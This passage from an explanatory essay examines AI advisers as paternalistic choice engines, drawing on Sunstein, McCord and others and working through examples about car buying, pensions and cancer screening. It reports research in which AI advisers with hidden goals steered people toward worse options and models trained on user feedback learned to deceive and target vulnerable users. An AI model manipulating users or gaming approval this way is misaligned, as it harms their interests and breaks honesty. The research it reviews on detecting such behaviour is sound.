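4. It estimates how she would choose unaided. In a study by Gillingham and colleagues that Sunstein cites, car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs like 16 to 39 cents on the price. Such a buyer would value the savings at between $780 and $1,900, and would reject the hybrid.
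5. It works out the internality. By buying the petrol car, Edna would cost her future self $4,870 − $3,000 = $1,870, so the engine recommends the hybrid.

Sunstein's example is a car that costs $800 more and saves $8,000 over ten years. Even a buyer who valued each dollar of savings at only 16 cents would value them at $1,280 and buy the car without help. An AI adviser is more useful when the options are closer in value.

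An AI adviser can also tailor its advice to each person. If Edna drove only 4,000 miles a year, the fuel savings would be worth about $1,950 and she should buy the petrol car. A law that made all cars more efficient couldn't be adjusted for how much each person drives.

Sunstein imagines the engine labelling three cars Good, Better and Best, or naming one as "Best For You" and showing the others on request. Edna could also ask it to take into account the harm her car does to the climate. The design determines how freely she can reject the advice. A mildly paternalistic engine might only recommend a car. A moderately paternalistic one might ask whether she is sure and make her click several times, and a highly paternalistic one might block the other options. Sunstein wants people to keep a high degree of freedom.

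### Explaining a bias or using it

Once the engine predicts that Edna is likely to ignore fuel costs, it can tell her so. It could explain that the hybrid costs $3,000 more but saves about $4,870, and that buyers often overlook the savings. The figures would be just as useful to someone with no bias.

The engine could instead leave that bias alone and use others. It could put the hybrid at the top because people tend to pick the first option, present the extra $3,000 as a small monthly payment, and warn Edna that she'll "lose $50 every month" with the petrol car. Even if all of this is true, she might buy the hybrid without comparing the total costs.

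Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car. It suggested ten tactics, such as showing them luxury cars first and letting them take the car home so they feel it is theirs. He presents the guide as a warning about self-interested sellers, but the same tactics could sell Edna a hybrid that is good for her. If the only aim is to make her better off, nothing rules them out. But Sunstein wants the law to guard against manipulation, so an engine would have to rely mainly on explanation, even if that persuaded fewer people.

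The order of a list is harder to judge, because every list has to have one. If Edna asks for the cars in order of total cost, the hybrid's place at the top gives her information about its cost. If the engine silently moves the hybrid up because she usually clicks on the first result, it is exploiting a bias, even though she might see the same list.

*Self++* (2026), a design framework for AI assistants, would let an assistant make options easier to notice and compare, but not covertly redirect people's goals or exploit their vulnerabilities. The assistant should show how it weighs factors such as cost, safety and enjoyment against each other, and let the user change the weights. Edna could then see that the hybrid came first because of fuel costs, and give them less weight if she disagreed.

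### Does the chooser still know best?

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) returns to Mill's and Hayek's point about how little outsiders know, and argues that choice engines can serve liberal goals. Brendan McCord attacks the idea in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, but first explains what it implies: if we should leave people alone because they know best, the case for doing so is weaker when an AI system has better information than they do. The system may, for example, have a fuller record of someone's medical history and spending than she does.

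This argument is somewhat persuasive. Software connected to Ruth's bank account would have access to the standing order her employer missed. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motivations from their interactions, though it warns that AI systems often phrase subjective judgments as if they were authoritative. Bank records also wouldn't show that Ruth is thinking of leaving her job to look after her father.

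Even when a system knows more, that isn't by itself a reason to steer anyone. If the engine has a fact that Ruth lacks, it can tell her. To justify working through her biases, we would also have to claim that she would choose badly even after hearing it. That may be true, but the engine's better information doesn't establish that her judgment or willpower would fail.

### What choosing does to the chooser

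McCord thinks Sunstein uses only half of Mill's argument. Mill also wrote that people's mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. So people should choose for themselves partly because choosing makes them better at it. McCord similarly reads Hayek as saying that people create the knowledge that makes markets work by trying things and living with the results, so it doesn't already exist for a computer to collect.

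McCord distinguishes agency, the ability to get what you want, from autonomy, deciding for yourself what to want. Edna may get a better car by using the engine, but if she never weighed cost against comfort, she got no practice at deciding which matters more to her. This hardly matters for one car. McCord worries about someone who follows an engine's advice on every significant decision for ten years. The better the advice, the more sensible it is for her to follow it, and the less practice she gets. By the end, she may be unable to tell when an engine has started to serve someone else.

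McCord's evidence comes mostly from learning and work. In a study by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who used ChatGPT did 48 per cent better on practice assignments but 17 per cent worse on exams taken without it. McCord also cites experienced programmers who worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI help while believing it made them faster, so people may not notice when AI fails to help them.

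The students' result is worrying because the point of practice is to learn. Edna isn't trying to get better at buying cars, and she can reasonably let that skill go, as most drivers have done with engine repair. McCord's objection is more convincing for decisions such as whether to change career, where much of the work is finding out what one wants.

### Who decides what counts as a bias?

McCord's other objection applies even to a single purchase. Choice engines are supposed to steer people towards what they would choose if well informed and unbiased. That requires deciding which choices are biased, and McCord argues that the engine will make that decision.

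The discount rate in Edna's example shows how this could happen. At 4 per cent, the fuel savings are worth $4,870 and rejecting the hybrid is a mistake. At 20 per cent, which may be a reasonable rate for someone paying off a credit card, the savings are worth only about $2,520 and the petrol car is the better buy. The better choice switches at about 15 per cent. Whoever sets the rate therefore decides whether Edna counts as biased, and she may never see what rate was used.

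Sunstein assumes that rational people add up their well-being over time, with a reasonable discount rate. He acknowledges that if we think of a person as a series of selves, it isn't obvious that John today must care about John next year. Many people would accept this assumption but could still disagree about which discount rate is reasonable.

The evidence of bias among car buyers is also mixed. Sunstein cites research in which buyers responded to changes in petrol prices, and other work in which telling people about fuel economy didn't change which cars they bought. This suggests that many buyers had already taken fuel economy into account. But he cites another study in which a significant number of buyers chose standard cars when a hybrid would have saved them money, and it was hard to find any other feature that explained their choice.

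An engine could avoid some of this by asking Edna whether she has expensive debts or needs the $3,000 for something else. The problem is harder if the engine learns what she wants from choices it has already influenced. If it keeps putting hybrids first and she keeps choosing them, her record will show that she likes hybrids. McCord calls this "constitutional drift" and thinks it ends with her preferences and the engine's recommendations matching. A default shaped Mary's preference too, since she would have liked whichever health plan she started with, but she had only one default.

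### An adviser that asks questions

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, agrees that people will need AI to help with the growing number of decisions they face. But he wants it to work like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students consider the main questions and leaves them free to disagree with the tutor. The aim is for people to reach judgments they would keep whichever relevant questions came up. Koralus calls this "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning.

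Koralus describes a man ordering dinner in a hurry. Left alone, he would order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would make the same choice after an hour's thought. But the delivery app asks if he has seen today's most popular dish, and he orders that for fear of missing out. On reflection, he wouldn't consider its popularity a good reason. Because a question can also exploit a bias, Koralus requires that the adviser's questions help people reach a view that would survive further thought.

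An adviser of this kind might ask Edna how long she expects to keep the car, show her the fuel savings, and let her decide. It might ask Ruth whether she knows that leaving the pension means losing her employer's contributions. If she still wanted to leave, it could help her fill in the form.

The tutor still has influence, since Koralus accepts that the tutor's own view guides which questions come up. An engine that asked Edna only about fuel would push her towards the hybrid without recommending anything. Questions also do little for people who know what they want to do but don't get round to it. Edna had thought enough about her pension but still hadn't joined it. An AI agent could ask "Shall I enrol you now?" and enrol her if she said yes, which wouldn't rely on her inertia.

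Koralus doubts that many people would choose an agent that steers them, and asks who would buy one that shows gruesome warnings whenever its owner wants a soda. He thinks personalised versions of many existing nudges make sense only if someone other than the user controls the system. He is probably right about the warnings, but gamblers who lock their own accounts show that some people want help restraining themselves.

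### A nudge that learns

*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump jolts a speeding driver but doesn't change in response, whereas Google Maps gives a driver who ignores a direction a new one based on where the car is now. Yeung uses "hypernudge" for influence that software keeps adjusting in this way. The software responds to each person's behaviour and to trends across the population, and it sends data to the designer, who can use it for other purposes. It can reach millions of people at once.

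Ruth's pension default is more like the speed hump. It is the same for everyone, and if she returns the form, it stops for about three years. Suppose an AI adviser aimed to keep her in the scheme. When she first tried to leave, it could tell her how much she would lose. If that failed, it could mention a colleague who regretted leaving. It could also record which message made her hesitate, and use that when she was choosing insurance or planning a holiday.

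Weak nudges can add up when software repeats them. If each new message had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of changing someone's mind, in line with the average effect that DellaVigna and Linos found, fifty messages would persuade about half of the people who received them. This estimate is probably too high, because people who resist one message are likely to resist the next. However, it also assumes that the software doesn't learn from earlier attempts, which could make the estimate too low.

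These features weaken several of the usual defences of nudging. Ruth's employer has to start her in the scheme or out of it, and an engine has to list options in some order, but neither has to find out which wording works best on Ruth. The freedom to opt out also protects her less if every refusal helps the system improve its next attempt.

Such a system is also harder to hold to account. Anyone can read the rules on automatic enrolment and campaign against them, but Koralus points out that if everyone gets a different nudge, people have no shared experience to complain about. He thinks a notice that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be as useless as a cookie banner. Yeung adds that the algorithms are typically trade secrets, and that by one estimate, reading all the privacy policies a person accepts would take 244 hours a year. Schmidt's argument that citizens can control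 a government's nudges therefore applies here only if somebody, such as a regulator, can inspect the system's objectives and what it has told people.

Levy and Sunstein both argue that people can sensibly treat a default as advice. This defence is stronger for a recommendation engine, because a recommendation based on how far Edna drives is better advice than a default chosen for everybody.

### Whom personalisation spares

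Yeung recognises that adjustable nudges have the advantage of allowing exceptions. A speed hump slows ambulances as well as careless drivers, and a uniform pension default similarly enrols people it harms along with those it helps. In the earlier example of forty workers, 28 gained $500 each and 12 with card debt lost $800 each, for a net gain of $4,400. An engine with data on people's debts might enrol only the 28, which would raise the gain to $14,000. Even if it wrongly enrolled three of the debtors and left out four people who would have benefited, the net gain would be $9,600.

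Sunstein suggests a similar scheme, in which an employer automatically enrols each worker in the plan most likely to suit them. He admits it may be hard to identify the right plan for, say, a cautious fifty-year-old with two children, but thinks it is easier to rule out bad ones. The scheme would still rely on inertia to keep people enrolled, but fewer of them would be stuck in a plan that was bad for them.

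An AI adviser could use its information about Ruth to follow her stated wishes, in which case it would leave her out of the scheme. But if it acted on its own estimate of her interests, it might enrol her, and it could predict much better than her employer what would keep her there.

The data that identifies the 12 debtors could also help a lender sell them another loan. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) attribute both the benefits and the harms of algorithms for consumers largely to greater personalisation. They think unsophisticated consumers are especially at risk.

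Even an honest engine might pass on someone else's influence. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that AI agents are more susceptible than people to choice architecture designed for people. If so, a carmaker could design its website to sway the engine, and Edna would receive the carmaker's nudge as if it were independent advice.

### What users accept

*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) studied how 305 people responded to AI assistants that took more or less initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. People broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. Yet they didn't always think such actions reduced their autonomy, so they may have had other reasons for resisting, such as doubts about the assistant's competence.

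This gives designers some reason to let the user make the final decision. It is weaker evidence that people would accept covert influence. An engine that secretly reframes Edna's options still leaves the final decision to her, so it might not provoke the resistance people show when an assistant buys something without asking. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* suggests that because AI is opaque, people may not notice when it restricts their autonomy, and so may not push back as they normally would. If so, a lack of complaints doesn't show that users agree.

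Agreeing to use an assistant doesn't mean agreeing to everything it does. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, imagines an app that suggests meals and silently leaves out certain foods because its data point to an intolerance the user doesn't know about. He compares this to a friend whose advice you welcome, but who hides good options because he thinks they wouldn't benefit you. You could reasonably object to that without regretting that you asked for advice.

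The user may also wonder whom to complain to. Kühler regards the app itself as the paternalist and compares it to an older child told by their parents to look after a younger one. Mills (2022) argues in *The autonomous choice architect* that humans must remain responsible for an AI system's influence. Kühler's comparison partly supports this, since parents who put an older child in charge are still responsible for what happens.

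## Can an AI system tell whether its influence benefits the user?

If the paternalistic exception covers AI advisers, it is only as safe as their judgment of what makes someone better off. Ruth's employer makes that judgment once, in public, for all its staff, whereas a chatbot would make it privately for each user, based on whatever that user has said and done.

### A missed gym session

Edna pays for a gym but stays at home on Tuesday evening. Her adviser could explain this in at least three ways. She may have present bias and give the later benefit of exercise only 0.7 of its full weight. She may love a quiet evening. Or she may wrongly believe one session does little for her health. Effort and benefit in the table are in the same made-up units.

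| Explanation | How going looks to Edna | Actual effect of going | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Costs 8, and the benefit feels like 0.7 × 10 = 7 | Gain of 2 | Getting her to go |
| Taste for rest | Costs 12, for a benefit of 10 | Loss of 2 | Leaving her alone |
| Mistaken belief | Costs 8, for a benefit that seems to be 6 but is 10 | Gain of 2 | Telling her the facts |

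She stays home in all three cases. An adviser that mistook her love of rest for present bias might get her to the gym by warning her about breaking her streak, which would leave her worse off.

The adviser could look for more evidence by asking her on Sunday to book Tuesday's session. If she has present bias, the effort and the benefit are now both in the future, so she compares 5.6 with 7 and books. If she loves quiet evenings, she compares 12 with 10 and doesn't. If she books and then stays at home, present bias would explain it, but she may also just enjoy feeling organised on a Sunday and never have much wanted to go. To rule this out, the adviser has to assume that Sunday's plan shows what she wants and that Tuesday's choice is the mistake. This is often sensible, but her behaviour can't establish it.

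*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that the problem is general. It models a person as a reward function, R, which is what she wants, and a planner, p, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and any pair of R and p explains it if p(R) = π. Every possible R fits, because it can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever the person wants. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

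When several explanations fit, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that some of the simplest are absurd:

- Edna wants nothing at all and just behaves as she does.
- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational, and wants the opposite of everything she does.

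Each of these explanations requires little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it affects her. But even a realistic explanation has a rival that is about as simple, because we can reverse both what she wants and how she acts on it. For example, "Edna wants to be fit and mostly acts on what she wants" becomes "Edna wants to be unfit and mostly does the opposite of what she wants".

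The argument is incomplete. How simple an explanation is depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal reasons to think that realistic explanations are more complex than absurd ones. But the reversed explanation is a problem even if they are wrong about that.

They call their result "no reason for despair" because an observer can make progress by making "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. People must already share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. An AI system trained on human writing has probably picked up many of them too, and would not conclude that Edna wants to be unfit.

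Shared assumptions help less where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested people on the kind of gambles Savage had got wrong. People gave different answers about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. People also disagree about how much comfort to give up for fitness, or how much to spend at thirty. An adviser could be confident on such questions only by assuming something that Edna or Ruth might reject.

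This problem is separate from the objection that there is no inner rational agent. Even if Edna has a single true set of preferences, her behaviour doesn't reveal it.

An AI adviser could ask the user whether its influence helped her, but people's answers about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and the adviser chooses the questions. If she says that she would rather have gone to the gym, it seems fair to assume that she is honest and knows her own mind, but her answer may still depend on how the adviser asked.

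### When influence changes the standard

An adviser can also change what a person wants, and so change the standard for judging whether the advice helped. Suppose Ruth values having money now at 5 and a pension at 2. After a year of conversations with her adviser, she still values having money now at 5 but values the pension at 9, and she joins the pension scheme. Joining is a loss of 3 by her original values and a gain of 4 by her later ones.

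A third possibility is to judge the choice by the values she would have developed without the adviser. She might have watched older colleagues retire and raised her value for B to 6, which would make choosing B a gain of 1.

| Whose values count | Value of A | Value of B | Effect of choosing B | Main cost of this standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's before the influence | 5 | 2 | Loss of 3 | Ignores anything she has learned since |
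| Ruth's after the influence | 5 | 9 | Gain of 4 | Lets the adviser pass by changing her |
| Ruth's if there had been no influence | 5 | 6 | Gain of 1 | Nobody can observe these values |

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight standards for judging an AI system whose users' preferences change, including versions of these three.

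An adviser judged by the user's initial values gains nothing by changing the user's mind, but it can still do harm. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Charlie, who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot trained to serve his initial values would encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them himself. Serving initial values can also change people in ways they later hate. Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An adviser serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

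Judging influence by the user's later values takes account of what the user has learned, but it also counts any influence as beneficial if it leads the user to approve of it. For example, a user may not want to see conspiracy theories. If a system turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he would want to see them all the time and would think the system had served him well.

A compromise is to judge each moment by the person's values at the time. In one example, Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 and each later one at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that plans far enough ahead will still convert him to believing them.

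Judging the adviser by the values users would have held without its influence avoids rewarding it for Bob's conversion. But people can also drift into bad values on their own. If Ruth would have grown contemptuous of saving without the adviser, it would have to treat that contempt as her real view. It would also get no credit for helping her reach better values than she would have reached alone.

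Carroll, Foote and colleagues propose a stricter test, which allows an AI system to influence someone only if every version of that person would prefer the result to having no system at all. Persuading Ruth to choose B fails, because she loses 3 by her first values. The adviser could still tell her about a cheaper phone contract, which she would welcome whatever she thought of pensions. But where the versions of Ruth disagree, the test may rule out everything the adviser could do. The researchers conclude that each of the eight standards either permits influence people wouldn't want or forbids too much. They assume that the system knows all of a person's possible preferences, whereas a real system would also face the difficulty of inferring them.

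The numbers also don't show how Ruth's mind changed. Her value for B may have gone from 2 to 9 because the adviser told her about her employer's contributions, or because it talked every evening about lonely old people who can't afford heating. Most people would call only the second manipulation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues similarly find that the same mathematical example can seem sinister or benign depending on the story told with it. So we have to look at the method to tell teaching from manipulation, which a test of benefit was supposed to make unnecessary.

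### Estimating what people would have wanted

Nobody can observe uninfluenced preferences, but it may be possible to estimate them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with software that chooses what to show people in a feed. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and what they chose, so that it can predict how their preferences change.
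2. Before launching a new recommender, use the model to simulate how it would change those preferences.
3. Compare the result with changes that seem safe. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the change that would happen if the feed were random, as a stand-in for having no recommender.
4. Train the recommender to hold people's interest while penalising it for moving them far from the safe changes.

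They tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences they could look up. A recommender trained only to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 by the preferences users had at each moment, but −0.08 by the preferences they had started with, because it had kept them engaged by changing what they preferred. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21, so engagement fell by about 30 per cent but users got far more of what they had originally wanted.

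This is encouraging, but the researchers designed the simulation so that the recommender would gain by shifting people's preferences, and they note that real people are more complicated. They also had to assume a rule for how people's choices follow from their preferences, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. If that rule is wrong, the estimates will be wrong too. The learned model also overestimated how well the unpenalised recommender served users' initial preferences, scoring it at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08, although it still ranked the penalised recommender higher.

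The method would be harder to apply to an adviser that talks. A random feed is a plausible stand-in for no recommender, but an adviser that answered at random would confuse people. A company could instead withhold its adviser from some users and compare what the two groups come to want. This would show the adviser's average effect, but not what Ruth would have wanted without it.

### What training on approval rewards

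Developers often train AI systems partly on people's approval. In a common method, people pick the answer they prefer from several. Developers use these choices to build a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like, and then train the AI system to produce answers that the model scores highly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that this is close to judging by later values, because people judge an answer after it has affected them.

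Suppose an AI adviser can talk to 100 people about pensions in two ways. A plain account of the costs and benefits satisfies 60 of them. A speech that frightens them about old age and then offers relief satisfies 80. Training on approval favours the speech whether all 80 were better off for joining a pension or half of them had card debt they should have paid off first, because the score doesn't include what happens to them afterwards.

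Approval is often a sign of benefit, since people tend to like correct and useful answers. Training on approval goes wrong when people like answers that don't benefit them, such as flattery. Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Science* that when people ask for personal advice, AI models endorse their actions 49 per cent more often than other people do.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models directly on the reactions of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. This behaviour is hard to catch, because if 2 per cent of conversations involve manipulation, an auditor who reads 50 at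 random has a better than one-in-three chance of seeing none. However, the users were simulated and the study was designed to test what happens when a system can game its feedback, so the results show a risk of this kind of training but don't measure how common the behaviour is in commercial products.

### Can users vouch for the benefit?

Libertarian paternalists want people to be better off as judged by themselves, so an obvious check on an AI adviser is to ask its users whether it helped them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested how well people can judge this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), which PNAS published in September 2026. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. For each decision, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be worse.

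Participants rated the options, talked to one of three AI advisers, and rated them again. One adviser tried to help, another had a hidden instruction to steer people towards a particular worse option, and the third had the same kind of instruction and a list of psychological tactics. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) explains that the hidden instruction was a scoring rule that gave the adviser 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one.

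The misaligned advisers raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight times. In the financial decisions, people switched to the best option in 31.7 per cent of cases with the honest adviser, compared with about 5 per cent with either misaligned adviser. The list of tactics didn't reliably add to the effect, so a company that banned those tactics but kept the hidden goal might achieve little.

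Most participants still found the misaligned advisers helpful. In the financial decisions, 86.8 per cent found the adviser with only a hidden goal helpful, as did 78.9 per cent for the one that also used tactics and 97.5 per cent for the honest one. A user's praise is therefore weak evidence that an adviser is honest. If an adviser is equally likely to be honest or to have a hidden goal, hearing that someone found it helpful raises the chance that it is honest from 50 per cent to only about 53. Hearing that someone did not find it helpful is more informative, because it raises the chance of a hidden goal to about 84 per cent, though this figure is based on very few people. Without being asked, 28.9 per cent of those who discussed money with the adviser that used tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

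Sabour and colleagues tested steering that harmed people. Their results bear on whether users can confirm that steering helped them, not on whether helpful steering is wrong or fails. If people call an adviser helpful after it has talked them into a worse option, then the same praise from someone talked into a pension is weak evidence that the advice was good. The researchers could tell good steering from bad because they had decided in advance which option was best, and nobody can do that for most real decisions.

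In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They looked for exchanges that could lead people to believe false things, make value judgments that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Serious cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

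To see how users rated such exchanges, the researchers analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 that had received a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential to undermine people's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs of actual damage to someone's values or actions. Some users, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations well.

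The ratings are low partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. Another plausible reason for the difference is that someone who sends a message soon sees how the other person reacts, regardless of Claude's assessment of the message, while someone who has accepted a conspiracy theory may interpret everything that happens as further proof. Asking users again later should therefore work best when they soon see clear results, and a saver may not see them for decades.

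These ratings have other limits. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Users also usually asked Claude to tell them what to do or to write the message for them, which is different from covert steering. Sharma and colleagues still warn that an AI system risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, "however well-intentioned" it is.

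The researchers also checked whether a standard preference model would discourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to produce such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Choosing replies this way barely changed the share that were disempowering. This is better than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but it means that developers who want to reduce disempowering replies probably have to train for that directly.

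### Trials of helpful influence

Other researchers have studied AI advice that is meant to help, and on saving and investing it often looks sensible. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) examines what would happen if people followed recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. More of them would hold diversified share funds, they would own fewer shares as they aged, and they would keep larger savings buffers. These changes would bring their behaviour closer to life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save over their lives. Someone who accepts the theory will count them as benefits, but Ruth might not.

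The advice also varied with users' gender, financial literacy and experience with AI. Some of this variation may be good tailoring, or reflect differences in how people ask for help. But it could also mean that two people with the same needs get different advice.

Different models can disagree too. In the pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), people divided their savings among investments modelled on Korean retirement products, saw an AI recommendation, and could then revise their choices. The experiment used two older OpenAI models, and GPT-4 Turbo recommended riskier portfolios than GPT-4o. If each model could use people's biases to get them into the portfolio it recommended, a saver's pension would depend on which model they happened to use.

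People can agree more easily on what counts as a benefit in some areas of health. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial with 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never completed screening for bowel cancer. Some read material written by experts, some read a single AI-written message tailored to people like them, and some talked to a chatbot. A control group got no message. On a 100-point scale, intentions to take a stool test rose by 12.9 to 13.8 points with AI and by 7.5 with the expert material. The chatbot did no better than the single message, although people spent an average of three minutes longer on it. For colonoscopy, AI did no better than the expert material.

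The researchers don't know how many people later got screened. People often don't follow through on their intentions, as happens after retirement seminars. Completed screening would also be a better measure than intentions because an adviser can't produce it just by making people feel good about the conversation.

A rise in intentions also doesn't show how the messages worked. They may have told people something new or exploited a bias. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), a trial with parents deciding about the HPV vaccine, includes one way to investigate this. The researchers used an AI model to rate how much each sentence in the chatbot's replies and in ordinary public health material relied on each of 23 persuasion strategies.

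*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing covert influence for someone's own good. In the study, 1,035 people talked with GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. In some conversations the model had a hidden goal that would harm the user, and in others one meant to be good for people. Some versions also drew on the user's personal profile. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a relevant statement.

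The researchers then checked whether AI models could tell from the transcripts how far each person's belief had moved. Existing tools for detecting manipulation were almost useless for this, which isn't surprising, since they are designed to spot tactics rather than measure effects. Four models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but the best of them was still off by about 14 points on average. Guessing "no change" every time would have been only slightly worse, since beliefs moved by about 16 points on average.

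For all four models, the correlations were lowest (0.18 to 0.34) when the hidden goal was good and the conversation was personalised, although for three of the models the size of the errors didn't differ reliably between conditions. An adviser that steers Edna for her own good would therefore find it hard to tell from the conversation how much it had changed her mind, let alone whether the change was good for her.

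## What do AI developers' rules and EU law say about beneficial manipulation?

If an AI adviser can't reliably tell when steering people helps them, whoever writes its rules can ban certain methods of influence even when they do good, or ban only influence that does harm. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of harm these rules try to prevent. Outcome harm comes from what someone is persuaded to do, such as putting her savings into a bad investment, and even an honest argument can cause it if the conclusion is wrong. Process harm comes from how an AI system persuades her, for example by exploiting her biases or misrepresenting the facts, so manipulation can cause it even if everything turns out well. El-Sayed and colleagues think existing safeguards focus too much on outcomes.

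Suppose Edna is 58 and keeps putting off a bowel cancer screening. Of 1,000 people like her, 10 will die of the disease in the next fifteen years without screening, and 7 with it. Her AI assistant could bring this up in three ways:

- It warns her that by skipping the screening she would face a risk of 10 in 1,000 instead of 7 in 1,000.
- It tells her only that skipping the screening would make her 43 per cent more likely to die of bowel cancer. This is true, since 10 is 43 per cent more than 7, but it hides how small both risks are.
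- It tells her that her risk without screening is 100 in 1,000, which is false.

Suppose she would book the screening only after hearing the false figure, and that it finds a growth early enough to save her life. She never learns that the assistant exaggerated.

### Anthropic's rule for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude AI models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training them. Claude may try to change people's beliefs and actions with evidence, demonstrations and good arguments. It may also appeal to their emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. But it must not use "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases", and the rule has no exception for cases where the person benefits. Claude must also not create false impressions, even with technically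 true statements.

These rules are nearly absolute. Anthropic wants honesty to work much like the constitution's "hard constraints", which Claude must never break, although it isn't one of them. Claude shouldn't even tell someone that it loves a gift it dislikes. Such strictness is unusual in the constitution, which mostly relies on judgment rather than fixed rules. Askell and colleagues think that fixed rules make most sense when mistakes are very costly, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate the model. An adviser's judgment of what is good for Edna seems unreliable in this way.

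Anthropic is this strict mostly because of effects beyond a single conversation. As AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what the systems tell them. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Because it deals with people repeatedly, a lie that seems right in one conversation can damage trust in later ones.

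A simple calculation shows how this last reason might work. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people like Edna would book a screening without any advice, 40 would after honest advice, and 45 would after an exaggerated warning. If the exaggeration becomes public, people who stop believing the assistant book at the original rate of 30 in 100. If more than a third of people stop believing it, fewer book than if it had been honest. Those who stop believing it may also ignore its advice about medicines or money, so a smaller loss of trust could cancel the gain.

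This argument depends on people finding out about the exaggeration. If nobody ever did, it would get five more people in every hundred to book, and the good it did would grow with the number of users, just as the harm would. One answer is that a widely used assistant's mistakes also reach more people. A doctor who exaggerates misleads her own patients, and another doctor may correct her, but an assistant with a wrong idea about screening could give it to millions of people at once. The constitution also gives a reason against manipulation that stays secret. It describes manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". Doing that to Edna would wrong her even if she never found out, which is a process harm.

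Under the constitution, Claude should also care about people's long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest", and treat them as adults who can work out what is good for them. So Claude could mention the screening without being asked if it reasonably thought Edna would want to know. It could also tell her it disagreed with her decision to skip it, but would then leave the decision to her.

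These honesty rules cover only what Claude itself sincerely asserts. If a health charity asked Claude to draft a frightening leaflet, this would be a question about harm under the constitution, and Claude would weigh the leaflet's likely harm against the good it might do. But a clinic that used Claude as its branded assistant could not instruct it to give Edna false information.

### Would a true warning pass?

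Claude could not tell Edna that her risk was 100 in 1,000. The warning about 43 per cent would probably break the rules too, because the constitution lists "selective emphasis" as a way of creating a false impression. Someone who hears only that figure may well think she is in much more danger than she is.

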